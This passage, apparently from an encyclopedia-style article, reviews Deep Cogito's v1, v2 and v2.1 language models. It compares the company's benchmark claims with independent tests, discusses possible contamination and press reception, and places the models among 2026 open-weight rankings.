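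Money may be part of the reason for the new emphasis, since the second step of the 2025 plan was to use more computation. SiliconANGLE reports that two other startups working on self-improving AI, Recursive Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence, raised $650 million and $1.1 billion in single rounds in 2026, many times Deep Cogito's total funding. Custom models bring in revenue, and the company's methods are easier to apply to them. Customers can provide examples from their own data and judge whether the answers are useful, which gives training an outside signal of which answers are good.

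## Benchmark claims, outside tests and reception

Deep Cogito launched each series with a claim about how its models ranked, backed by benchmark scores. In the v1 post, the company warned that these scores "only loosely correlate" with how well a model serves its users, and in the v2 post it mentioned internal evaluations that sometimes gave different results. It has not published those evaluations, so outsiders have to rely on the public benchmarks and a few independent tests.

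### The v1 scores

In April 2025, Deep Cogito claimed that each v1 model outperformed the best open model of its size on most standard benchmarks. It compared the direct answers with those of Meta's and Alibaba's own post-trained models. For reasoning, it used Alibaba's QwQ and a set of smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from its large reasoning model, R1. VentureBeat reported these results, among others:

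| Benchmark | Cogito model | Score | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70B, direct | 91.7% | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% |
| Aggregate | 70B, direct | 54.5% | Llama 4 Scout 109B | 53.3% |
| MATH | 70B, reasoning | 83.3% | DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 89.0% |
| MMLU | 8B, direct | 80.5% | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% |
| MATH | 8B, reasoning | 60.2% | DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 80.6% |

MMLU is a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MATH consists of competition problems. VentureBeat does not name the aggregate, but it is almost certainly the average score on LiveBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions, because the company's charts show no other average. The lead on LiveBench is small. Scout is also an MoE model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, about a quarter as many as Cogito 70B, so beating it is less impressive than the total sizes suggest.

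The models were weakest in mathematics. Deep Cogito chose not to train them to write very long reasoning chains, which may partly explain why they trailed DeepSeek's models. The base model probably mattered too. With reasoning on, the Qwen-based Cogito 32B scored 91.8% on MATH, 8.5 points more than the Llama-based 70B, which is over twice its size. On MMLU, the 70B scored slightly lower with reasoning (91.0%) than without it (91.7%).

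The largest gains were in tool calling, where a model writes a structured request to another program, such as a calendar or a search engine. Cogito 8B scored above 89% on every type of request, while Llama 3.1 8B scored between 35% and 54%. Deep Cogito explained in a footnote that most of this difference arose because Meta had not trained the Llama models properly for the task. When the company described the desired format in an ordinary prompt instead, the gap was much smaller. The scores are useful to someone choosing a small model for tool calling, but they are weak evidence that Deep Cogito's training made the model more intelligent.

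### An academic test of the v1 models

The most detailed independent test of the Cogito models comes from a peer-reviewed study of how much energy language models use. *Energy costs of communicating with AI* (2025), by Dauner and Socher of Munich University of Applied Sciences, compared 14 configurations of models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Four were Cogito 8B and 70B, each with reasoning on and off. The others were models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

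Every model answered the same 500 MMLU questions twice, with 100 questions each from philosophy, world history, international law, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics. In the first round, the models chose from four options. In the second, they answered without seeing the options, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether they were right. The researchers measured the electricity used by an Nvidia A100 processor and converted it to carbon emissions at the global average rate, so differences in emissions reflect only differences in energy use.

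| Model | Multiple choice | Free response | Overall | Emissions (g CO₂e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogito 70B, reasoning | 91.0% | 78.8% | 84.9% | 1,341 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 85.0% | 72.8% | 78.9% | 2,042 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.2% | 75.0% | 77.6% | 427 |
| Qwen 7B | 41.4% | 24.4% | 32.9% | 28 |

Cogito 70B with reasoning was the most accurate model in both formats. Its carbon emissions were 34% lower than DeepSeek R1 70B's, which supports the company's claim that its models reason efficiently. Qwen 2.5 72B, which did not write a reasoning chain, was about seven points less accurate overall than Cogito but used less than a third as much energy. It might be the better choice for someone running many easy queries.

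Dauner and Socher describe Cogito's gain inconsistently. Their results section reports a 7.6% improvement over Cogito 70B without reasoning, but their discussion reports a gain of 7.6 percentage points over DeepSeek R1 70B. Cogito scored 84.9% and DeepSeek 78.9%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points, or 7.6% in relative terms, so the figure is best read as the relative gain over DeepSeek.

The multiple-choice format favoured reasoning because models answering directly could give only one word, while reasoning models could write as much as they needed. Under this rule, Cogito 70B's direct mode did not make the top three, so it scored at most 80.2%, at least 10.8 points behind the reasoning mode. When both modes could write freely, the direct mode scored 76.4%, and the gap shrank to 2.4 points, or 12 questions out of 500. Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning on the multiple-choice questions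 may therefore have come from letting the model write out any working.

The one-word rule may also explain why the direct mode scored so far below the 91.7% that Deep Cogito reported for it on MMLU. The mix of questions was different too, with mathematics making up two of the five subjects. Compression may also have lowered the score. The processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, and a 70B model at its usual precision needs about 140, so the researchers probably ran reduced-precision versions, though they do not discuss this.

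The smaller model's output was less consistently short. On one abstract algebra question, Cogito 8B with reasoning on produced 37,575 tokens, the longest output in the study. Cogito 70B wrote no reasoning for some history questions, even with reasoning turned on, and Dauner and Socher inferred that the model did not need to reason to answer them.

The study covers five of the 57 subjects in one benchmark and warns against applying the results to much larger models. It therefore provides little evidence about v2 or v2.1, but good evidence that Cogito 70B was a strong model for its size in the spring of 2025.

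### Claims for v2

For v2, Deep Cogito compared its 671B model mainly with DeepSeek's latest models, which shared its base. It said that with reasoning on, the model matched R1 0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, with reasoning chains 60% shorter. It also said that in direct mode the model matched V3 0324, the March update of DeepSeek's general-purpose model. The company admitted that the model fell short of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, "albeit not by a lot", and added that those two were probably stronger than its benchmarks showed.

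Deep Cogito says Cogito matches DeepSeek's R1 0528 with 60% fewer reasoning tokens, or about 4,000 where R1 would need 10,000. It credits the saving to process supervision. Shorter reasoning is an improvement only if the answers stay as good, and the figures for both accuracy and length come from the company's own tests.

VentureBeat gave an example from the company's internal testing. Asked whether a train travelling at 80 mph could cover 240 miles in under two and a half hours, Cogito used fewer than 100 reasoning tokens to work out that it could not, while R1 used more than 200. This illustrates the claim, but one easy division problem cannot show how the models compare on hard questions that need a long chain of reasoning.

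### v2.1 against outside measurements

In November 2025, Deep Cogito called v2.1 "the best open-weight LLM by a US company" and wrote that it used fewer tokens on average than any reasoning model of similar ability. In the company's chart, which The Decoder reproduced, v2.1 used 4,894 tokens per question and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 9,178. Gemini used the most tokens of any model on the chart, so the gap between v2.1 and the others was smaller. Together AI's *Cogito v2.1 671B* page lists a price of $1.25 per million tokens, so an answer of average length costs about 0.6 cents.

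Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ran its own tests of v2.1. Its results are still available on other websites, including LLMBase's *Cogito v2.1 (Reasoning) vs Qwen3 Next 80B A3B (Reasoning)*, which compares them with those of Qwen3 Next, an Alibaba model released two months earlier. Qwen3 Next has 80 billion parameters, less than an eighth as many as v2.1, and uses only 3 billion per token. The first column below shows Deep Cogito's own scores, as given by Together AI, which hosts the model and so has an interest in selling it.

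| Benchmark | v2.1, company | v2.1, Artificial Analysis | Qwen3 Next, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.7% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 84.7% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 72.7% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 68.8% | 78.4% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | – | 41.0% | 38.8% |
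| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | – | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 46.3% | 60.7% |
| Long-context reasoning | – | 21.7% | 60.3% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | – | 15.6% | 9.2% |

On science and general knowledge, Artificial Analysis got almost the same scores as Deep Cogito. On AIME, its score was nearly 17 points lower, the equivalent of five problems out of 30. Deep Cogito averaged 32 attempts at each problem, so its higher score is unlikely to be luck. Different prompts, limits on answer length or problems with a hosted copy of the model could each have caused the gap. v2.1 beats Qwen3 Next at mathematics by Deep Cogito's score but clearly loses to it by Artificial Analysis' score.

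The long-context score may also reflect how a provider ran the model. Together AI describes v2.1 as accepting 128,000 tokens of input but lists a limit of 32,000 in its specifications. A service with the lower limit would have to truncate long documents. But v2.1 also trailed Qwen3 Next, a much smaller model, in programming and instruction following, where context length is a less likely explanation. Deep Cogito had advertised improvements in both areas and in long queries, which may be real compared with v2.

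A later copy of the data, Design for Online's *Deep Cogito: Cogito v2.1 671B* (2026), gives 16.7% for Terminal-Bench Hard and otherwise the same scores. The site also ranks v2.1 240th of 556 models, but the ranking is not much use because the site rates the model's intelligence at zero out of ten, apparently because it has no overall score from Artificial Analysis.

Deep Cogito reported a score of 42% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. It used a simple procedure in which the model found the relevant code and wrote one patch, without running tests to check it. Together AI gives 62.3% for o3 on the same benchmark. The set-ups may differ, but the figures hardly support Together AI's claim that v2.1 rivals o3.

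It is unsettled whether v2.1 was the best American open-weight model at its release. Its main rival was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Artificial Analysis as then calling gpt-oss-120b "the most intelligent American open weights model", though it ranked behind the leading Chinese models. Deep Cogito says v2.1 was better. The surviving Artificial Analysis scores do not include a direct comparison, and v2.1's losses to Qwen3 Next are a reason for caution.

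### Whether the models had seen the questions

Benchmark scores can mislead if the training data included the test questions, a problem known as contamination. In the v1 post, Deep Cogito said it had removed the test sets from all its training data using string matching, which catches exact copies but can miss questions that have been reworded or translated. The company did not describe any filtering in its posts on v2 and v2.1.

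Deep Cogito also could not filter the text that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had used for pretraining. MMLU questions are especially likely to appear in such text, because the benchmark's creators took them from publicly available practice exams and academic materials. If Llama's pretraining data included them, both Cogito 70B and Meta's own Llama models would score higher, so the difference between their scores is more informative than either score alone. AIME 2025 is safer because the competition took place after DeepSeek had released the base model for v2.1, although the problems could still have entered Deep Cogito's later training data.

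None of this is evidence that contamination occurred, but outsiders cannot check without the unpublished post-training data. Contamination would not explain the difference between the two AIME results, since a model that had memorised the problems should have done well in both tests.

### Press and users

VentureBeat's coverage was the most favourable and relied mainly on the company's scores and examples. It sometimes went further than the company, reporting that v2 exceeded DeepSeek V3 0324 in direct mode when Deep Cogito had claimed only to match it. It also counted Qwen1.5-72B among the "top open models" that v2 equalled, although Alibaba had released that model in early 2024. For v1, however, VentureBeat reported the poor mathematics results alongside the good ones.

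Willison listed v2 among several models released on the same day. He thought its distinctive contribution was distilling reasoning back into the model's parameters, which he called a form of self-improvement. He said he had not tried any of the models.

The Decoder was more sceptical about v2.1, and pointed out in its headline that the "best open-weight LLM from a US company" was a fine-tuned DeepSeek model. Both descriptions can be true, since post-training by an American company is enough for the claim as Deep Cogito worded it. But many readers would take the phrase to mean that an American company built the whole model, and a customer who wants to avoid Chinese models would need to know that DeepSeek did the pretraining.

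The v1 series was downloaded far more than v2.1 on Ollama, a service for downloading and running open-weight models. Ollama counted 1.7 million downloads of v1 about eleven months after its release, and 14,900 of v2.1 three weeks after its release. These counts cover very different periods, and they don't measure users, since one person can download a model many times. Size is probably the main reason for the gap, since people can run the smaller v1 models on their own computers, while Ollama offered v2.1 through its cloud service.

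### Open-weight models in December 2026

Other models have overtaken v2.1 since November 2025, whatever its rank was then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open-weight model trails the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

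The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, with 323 points, 177 days behind the closed models. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it used, and first or second among all the open-weight models it compared. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at the command line, Ergo scored 21.3%, against 35.7% for Kimi, the best Chinese open-weight model.

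Cogito v2.1 is not in the current Artificial Analysis ranking. Artificial Analysis' page *Cogito v2.1: Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the model's size and licence but no score. The Japanese version of the page gives the reason as "No publicly available API", meaning there is no online service through which to test the model. The index also now uses different tests from those Deep Cogito used in 2025. Its nine components include automating office software, working at a command line and solving research problems in physics.
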